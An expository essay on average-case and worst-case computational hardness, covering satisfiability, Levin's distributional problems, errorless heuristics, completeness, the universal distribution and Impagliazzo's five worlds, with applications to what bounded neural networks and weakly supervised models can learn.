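# Average-case and worst-case hardness, and what a bounded learner can represent of an intractable concept

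## Simple definitions, hard instances and weak supervisors

Average-case complexity theory studies how hard problems are on typical inputs, rather than on the hardest ones. It bears on machine learning because some properties that people would like a trained network to recognise can be defined in one line, yet as far as anyone can tell, every efficient procedure fails to decide them correctly on some inputs. Examples are "this formula is satisfiable", "White can force a win from this position" and "this statement has a short proof". Here, a yes-or-no property of this kind is called a *concept*, and each input to be judged is an *instance*.

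Satisfiability shows the gap most plainly. A Boolean formula combines variables, each either true or false, using AND (∧), OR (∨) and NOT (¬). The formula is satisfiable if some choice of values for the variables makes the whole of it true. Take

$$(x \lor y \lor z) \land (\lnot x \lor y \lor z) \land (x \lor \lnot y \lor z) \land (\lnot x \lor \lnot y \lor \lnot z)$$

The four bracketed parts are called clauses, and each variable or negated variable inside them is a literal. The formula is true only when all four clauses are true. Setting x and y to false and z to true makes them all true, so the formula is satisfiable. Three variables allow eight assignments, and each clause here rules out exactly one of them. For example, $(x \lor y \lor z)$ fails only when all three variables are false. The four clauses together leave four satisfying assignments. Adding the four remaining clauses of the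 same shape rules those out too and makes the formula unsatisfiable.

The definition of satisfiability stays the same when the formula grows to 1,000 variables and a few thousand clauses, but labelling the formula becomes much harder. Each three-literal clause rules out an eighth of the $2^{1000}$ assignments. These eighths overlap, and the formula is satisfiable unless together they cover every assignment. Anyone who finds a satisfying assignment can confirm it quickly by substituting the values, but a week of searching without finding one reveals little, since one may still exist among the unchecked assignments.

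### P, NP and their neighbours

Complexity theorists judge a procedure by how its running time grows with n, the length of the input. They call it efficient if the number of steps stays below some polynomial in n, such as $n^2$, and inefficient if the number grows exponentially, like $2^n$. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) concedes that a procedure taking $1.00000001^n$ steps would in practice be much faster than one taking $n^{10000}$. He defends the distinction partly on mathematical grounds, because it stays the same for almost any choice of machine or encoding, and partly on empirical grounds, because polynomial procedures have mostly turned out to be usable and exponential ones mostly have not.

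The class P contains the concepts that some efficient procedure labels correctly on every instance. NP contains the concepts whose yes-instances have a short *certificate*, a piece of evidence with which an efficient checker can confirm the answer. Satisfiability belongs to NP, and the satisfying assignment is the certificate. coNP contains the concepts whose no-instances have short certificates. Unsatisfiability belongs to coNP, since one satisfying assignment refutes the claim that a formula is unsatisfiable. Nobody knows whether every unsatisfiable formula also has a short proof of its unsatisfiability, but most researchers expect that some do not.

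Satisfiability is also NP-complete, as Stephen Cook proved in 1971 and Leonid Levin independently soon after. This means that for every NP concept, an efficient translation turns each instance into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the instance's answer is yes. An efficient procedure for deciding whether any given formula is satisfiable would therefore put all of NP in P.

In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann that Aaronson discusses, Kurt Gödel considered the problem of deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols in a fixed formal system. A computer could try all $2^n$ strings of symbols, but this would take far too long at n = 1,000. Checking a proposed proof line by line is quick, so the problem is in NP, and it too is NP-complete.

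Some questions about games fall in larger classes, such as PSPACE and EXPTIME. PSPACE contains the concepts that a procedure can decide with polynomial memory, however long it runs, and EXPTIME contains those it can decide in exponential time. Ordinary chess has finitely many positions and hence no growth rate, so theorists generalise it to n × n boards. "White can force a win" then means that White has a move such that, for every reply, White has a move, and so on until White wins. If the rules end every game within a polynomial number of moves, a procedure can explore the tree of possible moves while storing only the current line of play, so the concept is in PSPACE. Without such a limit, generalised chess is among the hardest problems in EXPTIME, and theorists have proved that no efficient procedure solves those. Halting, the question of whether a given program ever stops, is harder still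 because it is undecidable, meaning that no procedure answers it correctly for every program.

Generalised chess is provably hard, but the hardness of satisfiability rests on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which Aaronson notes essentially all complexity theorists assume in their work. AI systems have recently produced claimed results on related problems, but these don't settle the conjecture. On 23 November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic separately published claimed proofs, with computer-checkable versions, that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. VP ≠ VNP does not imply P ≠ NP, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) points out. OpenAI also claims to have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which satisfiability with three literals per clause takes exponential time. The scientists who proposed the hypothesis are among those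 examining the result, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. If the refutation stands, satisfiability is easier than most researchers believed, but it could still take far more than polynomial time.

All of this concerns *worst-case hardness*, meaning that every procedure is either wrong or too slow on some inputs. A concept that is hard in the worst case can still be manageable in practice. In an interview reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, the MIT theorist Ryan Williams remarks that people solve satisfiability all the time, especially for verification, while nobody knows how to do significantly better than $2^n$ in the worst case. Faster methods exist for formulas with three literals per clause. A randomised one that Uwe Schöning published in 1999 takes roughly $(4/3)^v$ steps on $v$ variables,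 which is about three trillion steps for 100 variables (feasible) and a 125-digit number of steps for 1,000.

Inputs on which a program fails can also look easy. Aaronson's example is a formula encoding the claim that 1,001 pigeons fit into 1,000 holes with no two sharing. A person sees at once that this is impossible, but large classes of satisfiability algorithms provably need exponentially many steps to establish it, because they keep trying out placements. Hardness in this sense depends on both the procedure and the input. No single formula is hard for every procedure, since some trivial program prints the right answer for that formula. The conjecture is that every efficient procedure fails on some formulas, which may differ from one procedure to another.

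### A network as a circuit

To apply any of this to a trained network, we usually model the network as a circuit. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines a circuit as a loop-free arrangement of gates, each of which takes some bits and outputs one bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from input to output. Depth corresponds to running time on an idealised computer that does everything it can in parallel (*Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, 2021). A threshold gate outputs 1 when at least some set number of its inputs are 1, and *Perfect diffusion is TC^0* (2025) describes it as "a binary neuron". A trained network's weights are fixed and its arithmetic has finite precision, so one pass over an input of a given length is a fixed pattern of bit operations, and therefore a circuit.

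Theorists have shown that transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, can be simulated by polynomial-size threshold circuits of constant depth if their numerical precision grows only logarithmically in the input length. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the argument, which builds a small circuit for each part of each layer and then connects these circuits. Since the number of layers is constant, the depth of the combined circuit is constant too. The circuit needs threshold gates because the attention mechanism averages over all positions in the input. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that the bound holds even at polynomial width.

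According to *Let Me Think!* (2025), if a common conjecture about threshold circuits is right, a transformer that answers immediately cannot in general determine whether two points in a graph are connected, although a short conventional program can do this easily. Letting the model write intermediate steps before it answers (chain of thought) removes much of this restriction. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect results showing that transformers with an idealised form of attention and polynomially long chains of thought recognise exactly the concepts in P.

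That gain is large, but the same limit still applies. A *bounded learner* is a trained network together with the limited computation it may spend on each input. If the limit is polynomial, the bounded learner is an efficient algorithm, and *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) states that no efficient algorithm solves an NP-complete problem exactly on all inputs unless P = NP. This result may not cover training a separate, larger network for each input length, because the weights might then contain information that no single program could generate. Ruling out an exact solution in that case requires the somewhat stronger assumption that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-size circuits.

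None of these limits on satisfiability is proven. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) notes that the best lower bounds against constant-depth threshold circuits are only slightly better than linear, which is too weak to yield any limit on constant-depth transformers. For general circuits, the known bounds on comparable problems were linear until late 2026, when two researchers noticed a slightly better one in an OpenAI preprint. That bound is for detecting duplicates in a list, and Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that it still awaits independent verification. The theory also describes growth rates, so it does not give the number of variables at which a particular network starts to fail. It does give good reason to expect that every network of practical size will fail on some formulas as they get longer.

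### Room for the table, time for the search

A network could get around this by memorising the answers only if the inputs were short. The concept's truth table has one entry for every possible input. For inputs of 100 bits that is $2^{100}$ entries, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, of one bit each. A network with a trillion 16-bit parameters has room for $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits, which is too small by a factor of about $8 \times 10^{16}$. It could hold the table for inputs of at most 43 bits. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) makes the same point about conversation, where a lookup table answers in constant time but its size grows exponentially with sentence length.

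Storage is not the obstacle, however. A hundred bits are enough to write down eight three-literal clauses over eight variables (three bits to name each variable and one for its sign). A program of a few lines can label any such formula by trying all 256 assignments, so it can replace the entire table. Most truth tables are in effect random strings and have no such short description, but satisfiability can be decided at every input length by a program that tries assignments until one works or none remain. Any large network has ample room for that program.

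The network lacks the time to run the short program. Suppose each of its trillion parameters takes part in one multiplication per token, and the network can generate up to a million tokens before it answers. It can then perform at most $10^{18}$ multiplications. On 100 variables, the short program may have to test $2^{100}$ assignments, more than a trillion for each multiplication. Schöning's method might make 100 variables feasible, but with a few hundred more, the worst formulas would again take too long.

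Training a network on the definition of a hard concept, or putting the definition in its prompt, does not give it an efficient algorithm for deciding instances of the concept. The definition of satisfiability, for example, explains how to check an assignment, but the network still has to search for one that works. Aaronson makes the same point about human knowledge with an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 faster than they can find the prime factors of 1591, although the two questions have the same content. Likewise, someone can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White has a forced win. On Aaronson's account, much of what people mean by knowing something is having an algorithm that answers a whole family of questions in reasonable time.

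### Weak supervision

The people who train the network run into the same limits, often sooner. In *weak supervision*, a less capable human or model (the *weak supervisor*) labels the training data for a more capable model (the *strong student*). *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested this arrangement by having smaller language models label data for larger ones, as a stand-in for humans supervising systems more capable than themselves. The hope is that the labels need only identify the intended concept, and that the student will then apply it where the supervisor cannot.

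Some theory supports the hope. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, in a regression setting and under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its weak teacher by at least the amount they disagree. For classification, it traces the main limits to the teacher and the training objective, and notes that a student trained too long overfits to the teacher's labels.

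Suppose a supervisor labels formulas using a search program that gets one minute per formula, answering "satisfiable" if the program finds an assignment and "unsatisfiable" otherwise. On small or easy formulas, the labels are right. On some larger ones, the program runs out of time and the supervisor labels a satisfiable formula "unsatisfiable". The correct labels fit both the intended concept, satisfiability, and the concept "a minute's search finds an assignment". A student with a thousand times the supervisor's computation could classify many more formulas correctly than the supervisor can, but it could not classify every formula correctly unless P = NP, however good the labels are.

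So the student can at most match satisfiability over some range of inputs. Theorists make this range exact with a *distributional problem*, which pairs a concept with a probability distribution over its instances. Anyone who relies on a student trained this way has to find out which inputs the weak supervisor's labels in effect select, and whether being correct on those inputs is enough to oversee a system more capable than the supervisor.

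## Levin's definition of easy and hard on average

A distributional problem is a pair (L, D), where L is the concept and D is the distribution over its instances. Strictly, D is a sequence of distributions $D_1, D_2, \dots$, one for each input size n, because efficiency depends on how running time grows with size. Satisfiability paired with random formulas that have three literals per clause is one distributional problem, and satisfiability paired with the formulas that a chip maker's verification tool produces is another. An algorithm can do well on one and badly on the other. Levin's two-page paper *Average Case Complete Problems* (1986) introduced these pairs, along with the theory's central definitions and its first completeness theorem.

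### Computable and samplable distributions

The theory has to restrict D, because otherwise D could concentrate on the inputs that efficient algorithms fail on, and average-case hardness would be the same as worst-case hardness. Levin required D to be *computable*, meaning that an efficient algorithm can calculate, for any string x, the total probability of all strings up to x in dictionary order. A weaker requirement is that D be *samplable*, meaning that an efficient randomised program can generate inputs with the right probabilities.

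Every computable distribution is samplable. A program can sample from it by picking a random number between 0 and 1, then using binary search to find the string at which the running total of probability reaches that number. The converse is probably false. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from a random one. Running the generator is easy, so its output distribution is samplable. But an efficient way to calculate a given string's probability would show whether any seed produces it, and would therefore be a test that tells the generator's output from random strings.

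Ben-David, Chor and colleagues (1989), in *On the Theory of Average Case Complexity*, proposed samplable distributions because Levin's condition seemed too restrictive. The argument for these distributions is that if nobody can generate hard formulas in a reasonable time, nobody will run into them. Bogdanov and Trevisan suggest that any distribution occurring in nature should be samplable, and that whoever generates the inputs will in practice have the same computational resources as whoever solves them. Levin had already compared these problems to a fair game between a supplier of questions and a supplier of answers, both limited to efficient randomised computation.

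The definitions slightly favor the solver, because they fix the sampler first and then let the solver's polynomial time bound be larger than the sampler's. In practice the sampler may use more time than the solver, for example if an adversary spends a year looking for formulas that defeat one particular program.

The person who samples an instance may also know things about it that the solver doesn't. Ben-David and colleagues observe that when a distribution is computable, anyone can recover suitable random choices for the standard sampler from the instance itself, so knowing those choices doesn't help, and a hard instance is hard even for the person who made it. With a samplable distribution, one party may be able to generate instances that are hard only for the other.

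### Why expected running time is a bad measure

The obvious definition of "easy on average" is that the expected running time is polynomial. Bogdanov and Trevisan show what goes wrong with an example. Suppose algorithm A takes about $n^2$ steps on all inputs of length n except for $2^{n/2}$ of them, on which it takes $2^{n/2}$ steps. If all $2^n$ inputs are equally likely, the slow ones add

$$\frac{2^{n/2}\cdot 2^{n/2}}{2^n} = 1$$

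step to the average, so the expected time is polynomial. Now let algorithm B do the same job but take the square of A's time on every input. B needs $n^4$ steps on ordinary inputs and $2^n$ on the slow ones, which now add

$$\frac{2^{n/2}\cdot 2^{n}}{2^n} = 2^{n/2}$$

steps to the average, and the expected time is exponential.

At n = 100 and a billion steps per second, B finishes in a tenth of a second on all but about one input in $10^{15}$, yet its expected running time is 13 days. Most people would still call B fast on typical inputs. Simulating one kind of idealised computer on another can also square the running time, so a definition based on expected time would make "easy on average" depend on the choice of machine. Ben-David and colleagues add that an algorithm with polynomial expected time can lose that property when it calls a subroutine that always runs in polynomial time.

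The median doesn't have this problem, but it is too lenient. For example, an algorithm that takes $n^2$ steps on two thirds of inputs and $2^n$ steps on the rest has a polynomial median. The 99th percentile would be stricter, but the choice of 99 is arbitrary.

Levin's solution was to let an algorithm take very long on some inputs, provided that such inputs become rarer as the time they need increases. In the form that Bogdanov and Trevisan use, an algorithm runs in polynomial time on average if there is a constant c > 0 such that for every size n and every time T,

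$$\Pr_{x \sim D_n}\big[\text{time on } x \text{ exceeds } T\big] \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{poly}(n)}{T^{c}}.$$

Algorithm A satisfies this with c = 1, since a share $2^{-n/2}$ of the inputs takes $2^{n/2}$ steps. Algorithm B satisfies it with c = 1/2. Squaring the running time of any algorithm that satisfies the definition only halves c, because the squared time exceeds T exactly when the original time exceeds $\sqrt{T}$. The algorithm that is slow on a third of its inputs does not satisfy the definition, because just below $T = 2^n$ the probability of running longer than T is still 1/3, while the bound is close to zero for large n.

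The constant c determines how much more time an algorithm needs to solve a larger share of inputs. With c = 1/2, halving the bound on the unsolved share takes four times as long. For any c, polynomial time is enough to solve all but a 1/n share of inputs of size n, and a larger polynomial is enough to solve all but a $1/n^{10}$ share.

Levin's own version averages a small power of the running time t(x) and requires the result to grow at most linearly with n. Ben-David and colleagues derive it from the worst-case definition, which requires $t(x) \le n^k$ for every x. Taking the k-th root and dividing by n gives $t(x)^{1/k}/n \le 1$, and Levin's version bounds the average of the left-hand side. They report that when asked to justify the definition, Levin sometimes said that it was the natural one and sometimes that it didn't matter, because his theorems depended only on how he defined reductions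 and completeness.

### Answers that are never wrong and answers that are rarely wrong

Nobody can wait for an exponentially long computation to finish. In practice, people stop the algorithm after some time and record that it gave no answer. An *errorless heuristic* for (L, D) with failure probability δ is an efficient algorithm A that outputs either the correct answer L(x) or the symbol ⊥, meaning "don't know", with

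$$A(x) \in \{L(x), \bot\} \ \text{ for every } x \text{ that } D_n \text{ can produce}, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim D_n}[A(x) = \bot] \le \delta(n).$$

A *heuristic with errors* always answers, and its only guarantee is

$$\Pr_{x \sim D_n}[A(x) \ne L(x)] \le \delta(n).$$

Both definitions also apply to networks, with a separate circuit for each input length and a limit on circuit size instead of running time. For a randomised algorithm, "errorless" means that no input is likely to produce a wrong answer. Unlucky coin tosses can still occasionally produce one, but repeating the run makes this as unlikely as the user wants.

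A scheme is an algorithm that takes δ as a parameter and runs in time polynomial in n/δ. An errorless scheme exists exactly when some algorithm meets Levin's condition. Given such an algorithm, the scheme runs it for $(\mathrm{poly}(n)/\delta)^{1/c}$ steps and outputs ⊥ if it hasn't finished. Conversely, running an errorless scheme with δ = 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on until it gives an answer yields an algorithm that meets Levin's condition. Each round takes polynomially longer than the last, and the bound on the share of unanswered inputs halves.

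The supervisor's search program in the earlier example, which gets one minute per formula, is an errorless heuristic if it outputs ⊥ when the minute runs out. If the supervisor writes "unsatisfiable" instead, it becomes a heuristic with errors. Any errorless heuristic can be converted this way, since any answer can replace ⊥. Reversing the conversion would require finding out which answers were guesses.

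The conversion can look like an improvement because it can raise measured accuracy. Suppose an errorless heuristic labels 9,900 of 10,000 formulas and outputs ⊥ on the other 100. Replacing each ⊥ with a coin toss gives about 9,950 correct labels, but also about 50 unmarked errors. Before the coin tosses, someone relying on the labels could have sent only the 100 open cases to a slower program or a human expert. Afterward, they would have to recheck all 10,000. Machine-learning researchers use the term abstention for a model's output of ⊥ in place of an answer.

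The two kinds of heuristic also behave differently when the distribution of inputs changes. Take the concept "the string starts with ten zeros, and the rest is a program that eventually halts". This concept is undecidable, but only one random string in 1,024 starts with ten zeros. A heuristic that always answers "no" is therefore wrong on less than 0.1% of random strings. An errorless heuristic can answer "no" on strings that don't start with ten zeros and ⊥ on those that do, so it also answers more than 99.9% of random strings correctly. If the inputs are restricted to strings that start with ten zeros, the errorless heuristic always answers ⊥, which is useless but never wrong, while the other heuristic is wrong about every program that halts.

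So an errorless heuristic's answers are always correct, and the distribution determines only how often it gives one. If a heuristic makes errors, the distribution also determines how often its answers are correct. The example also shows that we can infer little about how hard a concept is from a low error rate at one fixed level. As Bogdanov and Trevisan note, some undecidable concepts have efficient heuristics whose error rate is as low as $1/n^c$, but none has a scheme, because δ can be set below the probability of any single string, and the scheme would then have to be right about all of them.

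Cryptography provides a less artificial case. Let G be a generator that turns n − 1 random bits into n bits, and let the concept be "y is an output of G". At most half of all n-bit strings are outputs, so an errorless heuristic that outputs ⊥ on at most a quarter of random strings must answer "no" on at least a quarter of them. It never answers "no" on an output of G. The frequency of "no" answers would therefore distinguish G's outputs from random strings, and G would not be secure. The argument doesn't work for a heuristic that makes errors, because it may also answer "no" on outputs of G.

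### Reductions and domination

A *reduction* is an answer-preserving translation of the kind used to define NP-completeness. If f is a reduction from a concept L to a concept L′, a procedure that is correct on every instance of L′ can also be used to solve every instance of L. A procedure that is correct only on average might not carry over in this way, because f might send common instances of L to extremely rare instances of L′ on which the procedure fails.

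Binary search shows how this can happen. Suppose a procedure decides whether a formula has a satisfying assignment at or before a given assignment in dictionary order. If the procedure is always right, repeated halving finds the earliest satisfying assignment after one question per variable. But if it is right only on average over random pairs of a formula and an assignment, the search can fail. The last questions in every search concern assignments very close to the earliest satisfying one. Such pairs are so rare that the procedure could get all of them wrong and barely change its error rate. The search would then find the values of the first few variables and miss the rest, on every satisfiable formula.

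Levin ruled this out by requiring *domination*. A reduction from (L, D) to (L′, D′) must not generate any instance y much more often than D′ does. For some polynomial p, and with m as the size of the translated instances,

$$\sum_{x:\, f(x) = y} D_n(x) \;\le\; p(n)\, D'_m(y) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

The proof that this suffices is short. Let B be the set of instances on which a heuristic for (L′, D′) fails, and run that heuristic with failure probability δ/p(n). Answering x by translating it and running the heuristic on f(x) fails only if f(x) lands in B, and

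$$\Pr_{x \sim D_n}[f(x) \in B] \;\le\; \sum_{y \in B} p(n)\, D'_m(y) \;=\; p(n)\, D'_m(B) \;\le\; p(n) \cdot \frac{\delta}{p(n)} \;=\; \delta.$$

The proof works whether "fails" means giving a wrong answer, answering "don't know" or timing out, and it applies to circuits as well as programs.

It also applies when f changes nothing and L′ is L. If D′ gives every input at least a tenth of the probability that D gives it, then a heuristic that is wrong on 0.1% of inputs from D′ is wrong on at most 1% of inputs from D. For example, a network with 0.1% error on an equal mixture of ten sources of formulas has at most 1% error on each source. There is no such bound for a source that isn't in the mixture.

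Ben-David and colleagues made the search for certificates work on average by asking about each bit of the certificate separately. If a formula has n variables and only one satisfying assignment, we can give the question "is variable i true in it?" 1/n of the formula's probability, so domination holds with p(n) = n. If there are several satisfying assignments, adding random constraints leaves exactly one with reasonable probability. They conclude that if every NP concept is easy to decide on average, then certificates are also easy to find on average. This result applies to NP as a whole and needs randomness, so a network that can decide one particular concept may still be unable to produce certificates for it.

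### A hardest problem on average

Under this notion of reduction, some distributional problems are at least as hard as all the others in a large class, just as satisfiability is in the worst case. The standard example is *bounded halting*, where an instance consists of a checking program M, an input x and a time limit t. The answer is yes if some certificate makes M accept x within t steps. In a random instance, coin tosses determine both M and x. Levin's completeness result, as Bogdanov and Trevisan present it, is that if bounded halting is easy on average for these random instances, then every NP concept is easy on average under every computable distribution.

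The corresponding worst-case theorem is almost immediate, because an instance x of an NP concept with checker M can be translated into (M, x, t) for a large enough t. But this translation can violate domination. If x is 500 bits long and D gives it probability 1/1,000, coin tosses would produce x with probability only $2^{-500}$, so the translation turns a common instance into one that practically never occurs.

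The solution is to compress x first. The probabilities of all strings, laid end to end, divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, and the segment for x has length D(x) = 1/1,000. Some binary fraction with at most ten digits falls inside that segment. With one extra bit to mark the type of code, x gets a code of at most 11 bits, which coin tosses produce with probability at least 1/2,048. More generally, an input of probability D(x) gets a code of about $\log_2(1/D(x))$ bits, whose probability under coin tosses is close to D(x). The reduction pairs this code with a new program that decompresses it and then runs M. Computing the code requires the running totals of probability, so D has to be computable.

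Levin's original paper proved completeness for a tiling puzzle. Each tile has a letter at every corner, and tiles may touch only where their letters match. The problem is to decide whether a given row of tiles can be extended to a full square. Rows of tiles can represent successive states of a computer, so a completed square records a computation. *Average Case Completeness* (Gurevich, 1991) gives more complete problems and proves a limit on what deterministic reductions can achieve.

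Computable distributions leave out cases such as the output of a pseudorandom generator, and critics thought the hard instances might be found there. *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances than Picking Uniformly at Random* (Impagliazzo and Levin, 1990) showed that if bounded halting is easy on average for uniformly random instances, then every NP concept is easy on average under every samplable distribution, including these. A sampler may well produce harder satisfiability formulas than coin tosses do, but if its formulas are hard on average, then bounded halting is also hard on average for uniformly random instances.

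The compression step doesn't carry over, because nobody knows how to compress pseudorandom strings efficiently. One of their proofs instead uses a randomised encoding that can be decoded uniquely only some of the time. The reduction tries many encodings and uses certificates to recognise a success. The draft by Ben-David and colleagues ends with a note that this result makes the theory very robust and removes the need to look for a broader class than Levin's.

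We can conclude little from these theorems about any particular source of formulas. If any NP concept is hard on average under a samplable distribution, then so is satisfiability, but the distribution the proof provides is, in Bogdanov and Trevisan's words, "a very unnatural one". Researchers believe that random three-literal formulas are hard at certain ratios of clauses to variables, but Bogdanov and Trevisan know of no hardness result that supports this. Predicting how well a network will do on formulas from a given tool still requires studying that tool's distribution directly.

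### The universal distribution

Without the restriction to samplable distributions, the difference between average and worst case can disappear. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. The *universal distribution* gives x a probability of about $2^{-K(x)}$, so simple strings are likely and random-looking ones are rare. It dominates every computable distribution, up to a constant factor that depends on the distribution, because the compressed code from the previous argument is a short description of x.

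Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, proved the equality in their title for every algorithm. An algorithm that takes time T(n) on average over the universal distribution takes at most a constant times T(n) on its worst input, as a post on the blog Computational Complexity (2004) explains. In the version for errors, which Bogdanov and Trevisan credit to Levin as well, a decidable concept is in P if an efficient heuristic for it is wrong with probability at most $1/n^3$ over inputs of length n drawn from the universal distribution.

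The proof turns the heuristic's mistakes into simple strings. Suppose that heuristic A makes at least one mistake at length n, and let x be the first string of that length, in dictionary order, on which it does. A program can find x by going through the strings of length n in order, running A and comparing its answer with the correct one, which it can work out slowly because the concept is decidable. The only part of this program that depends on n is the number n itself, which takes about $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n$ bits to write down. For some constant C, x therefore has probability at least

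$$\frac{1}{C\, n\, (\log_2 n)^2}.$$

For large n this is more than $1/n^3$, so this one mistake would put A over its permitted error rate. A therefore makes no mistakes beyond some input length, and a finite table can correct its mistakes on shorter inputs.

For a network, labeling simple formulas correctly on average, with simpler formulas counting for more, is no easier than labeling every formula correctly. If a single efficient program met the $1/n^3$ standard for satisfiability at every length, satisfiability would be in P.

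The result limits actual networks much less, because the constant C depends on the length of A. The trillion-parameter network from the earlier example may have no description much shorter than its weights, which run to trillions of bits. Describing a formula as "the first formula that this network gets wrong" then takes far more bits than writing it out. The theorem applies to one fixed program as inputs grow without limit, and gives no useful bound on such a network's error rate on formulas of ordinary size.

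Inputs from the universal distribution also don't arise in practice, because no efficient program can sample it. If one could, trying all its coin tosses would reveal the least likely string of each length. That string would then have a short description, which would make it likely, a contradiction. Ben-David and colleagues give a more modest example of the same effect. They show that if P ≠ NP, some NP concept is hard on average under a distribution computable in exponential time. They build the distribution by going through all algorithms in turn and putting some weight on inputs where each one is wrong or slow.

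Antunes and Fortnow (2005), in *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, bring the idea closer to practice by also requiring the programs to produce x within a time limit. Under a hardness assumption they consider reasonable, the resulting distribution is samplable and dominates all other samplable distributions. Under the same assumption, they determine exactly how long the worst inputs can take for a concept that is easy on average under every samplable distribution.

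A concept that is easy on average might still be hard in the worst case. Nobody has shown that P ≠ NP implies that some NP concept is hard on average under a samplable distribution. Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) describes five possible worlds that differ in which kinds of hardness exist.

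## Whether hardness in the worst case implies hardness on average

To distinguish Impagliazzo's five possible worlds, we also need the concept of a *one-way function*, a function f that is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. Given f(x) for a random x, every efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding some x′ with f(x′) = f(x). The usual candidate is multiplication of two large random primes, since nobody knows an efficient way to factor the product on an ordinary computer.

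| World | What holds there | Is there a good network for every samplable distribution of NP instances? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | Yes, and it can be right on every instance |
| Heuristica | NP is hard in the worst case but easy on average under every samplable distribution | Yes, though perhaps a different one for each distribution |
| Pessiland | Some NP concepts are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | No |
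| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but strangers cannot agree on a secret over a public channel | No |
| Cryptomania | Strangers can agree on a secret over a public channel (public-key cryptography) | No |

"No" means that there is at least one concept and distribution on which every efficient algorithm fails. Good networks may still exist for many other distributions. Impagliazzo left open whether his worlds concern programs or circuits, and the circuit version is the relevant one for networks trained separately at each input length.

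"Yes" means only that a good network exists, and training might not find it. Training could find it in Algorithmica, where any solution that can be checked quickly can also be found quickly. Checking a circuit against a list of labelled examples is quick, so an efficient procedure could find the smallest circuit that fits them. Impagliazzo imagines a computer learning English grammar this way, from enough correct and incorrect sentences.

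Heuristica contains hard instances, but finding them is intractable, so in practice it might look like Algorithmica. Impagliazzo gives two reasons to doubt this. One is that a problem may take longer to solve the longer it took to find. Suppose that solving a problem takes twice as long as finding it, and that each solution leads to the next problem. If the first problem takes time T to find, it takes 2T to solve, so the second appears after 3T and takes 6T to solve. The third appears after 9T, and the eleventh after about 59,000T.

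His other reason comes from circuit design, where a chip designer may want the smallest circuit that computes some function. In Algorithmica, one algorithm could check whether a circuit computes the function, and a second could use it to search for the smallest circuit that passes. In Heuristica, the checking algorithm works on most circuits, but minimal circuits are rare and it may get them wrong. Deciding whether a circuit is the smallest for its function is a problem in the *polynomial hierarchy*, which extends NP to definitions that alternate between "there is" and "for every" a fixed number of times. Impagliazzo considered it a central open problem whether the whole hierarchy is easy on average if NP is. He also left open whether NP could be easy for heuristics with errors but not for errorless ones.

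In Pessiland, anyone can generate hard instances, but not together with their answers. Suppose a program tosses coins and outputs a formula with a satisfying assignment. The map from coin tosses to formulas is easy to compute, so in Pessiland it is also easy to invert. A solver can therefore recover coin tosses that lead to the same formula, rerun the program and read off an assignment. Impagliazzo calls this the worst of all possible worlds, since it has hard problems but no cryptography. It does have one advantage, which is that an efficient method could learn from examples to predict an unknown algorithm's outputs on a samplable distribution.

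In Minicrypt and Cryptomania, someone can pick x, publish f(x) and ask others for a preimage while already knowing one. Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was closest to the real world, but warned in 1995 that the evidence was mainly that people had tried for twenty years to factor integers and solve a related problem quickly, and had failed. *The Journey from NP to TFNP Hardness* (Hubáček, Naor and Yogev, 2016) adds a sixth world, Obfustopia, where any efficient program can also be scrambled so that it still works but hides how it works.

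If one-way functions exist, some NP concept is hard on average, and if some NP concept is hard on average, then P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved either converse. Bogdanov and Trevisan's *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* gives an example of why a function that is hard to invert in the worst case may not be one-way. The function takes a formula and an assignment, and outputs the formula with a mark for whether the assignment satisfies it. Inverting the function on every output would solve satisfiability. But a random assignment satisfies a random formula of 100 three-literal clauses only about once in 630,000 tries, so nearly every output is marked "not satisfied", and inverting it only takes an assignment that makes one clause false.

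### Where the two kinds of hardness coincide

For some larger classes, worst-case hardness does imply average-case hardness. *Average-Case Hardness of NP from Exponential Worst-Case Hardness Assumptions* (Hirahara, 2021) cites a proof that PSPACE is hard on average under samplable distributions if and only if PSPACE ≠ P. A similar equivalence holds for EXPTIME. The proofs rely on random self-reductions, which compute the answer on any input from answers on random inputs.

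Lattice problems partly connect worst-case and average-case hardness in NP. A lattice is the set of all sums of whole-number multiples of some given vectors, and the problem is to find its shortest nonzero vector. Miklós Ajtai showed in 1996 that an algorithm that does this well on average, for a certain samplable distribution of lattices, could be used to solve an approximate version for every lattice. Cryptographers have built public-key systems whose security rests on the worst-case hardness of such problems. But the approximate problem is in both NP and coNP, so it is unlikely to be NP-complete, and its hardness would not follow from P ≠ NP.

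For NP-complete concepts, P ≠ NP implies that efficient algorithms make more than a few mistakes. Hemaspaandra and Williams (2012), in *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms*, explain that if a polynomial-time algorithm is wrong on at most polynomially many inputs of each length, for even one NP-hard concept, then P = NP. This guarantees very little about average-case hardness, because even $n^{10}$ mistakes at length 1,000 would be only about $10^{-271}$ of all binary strings.

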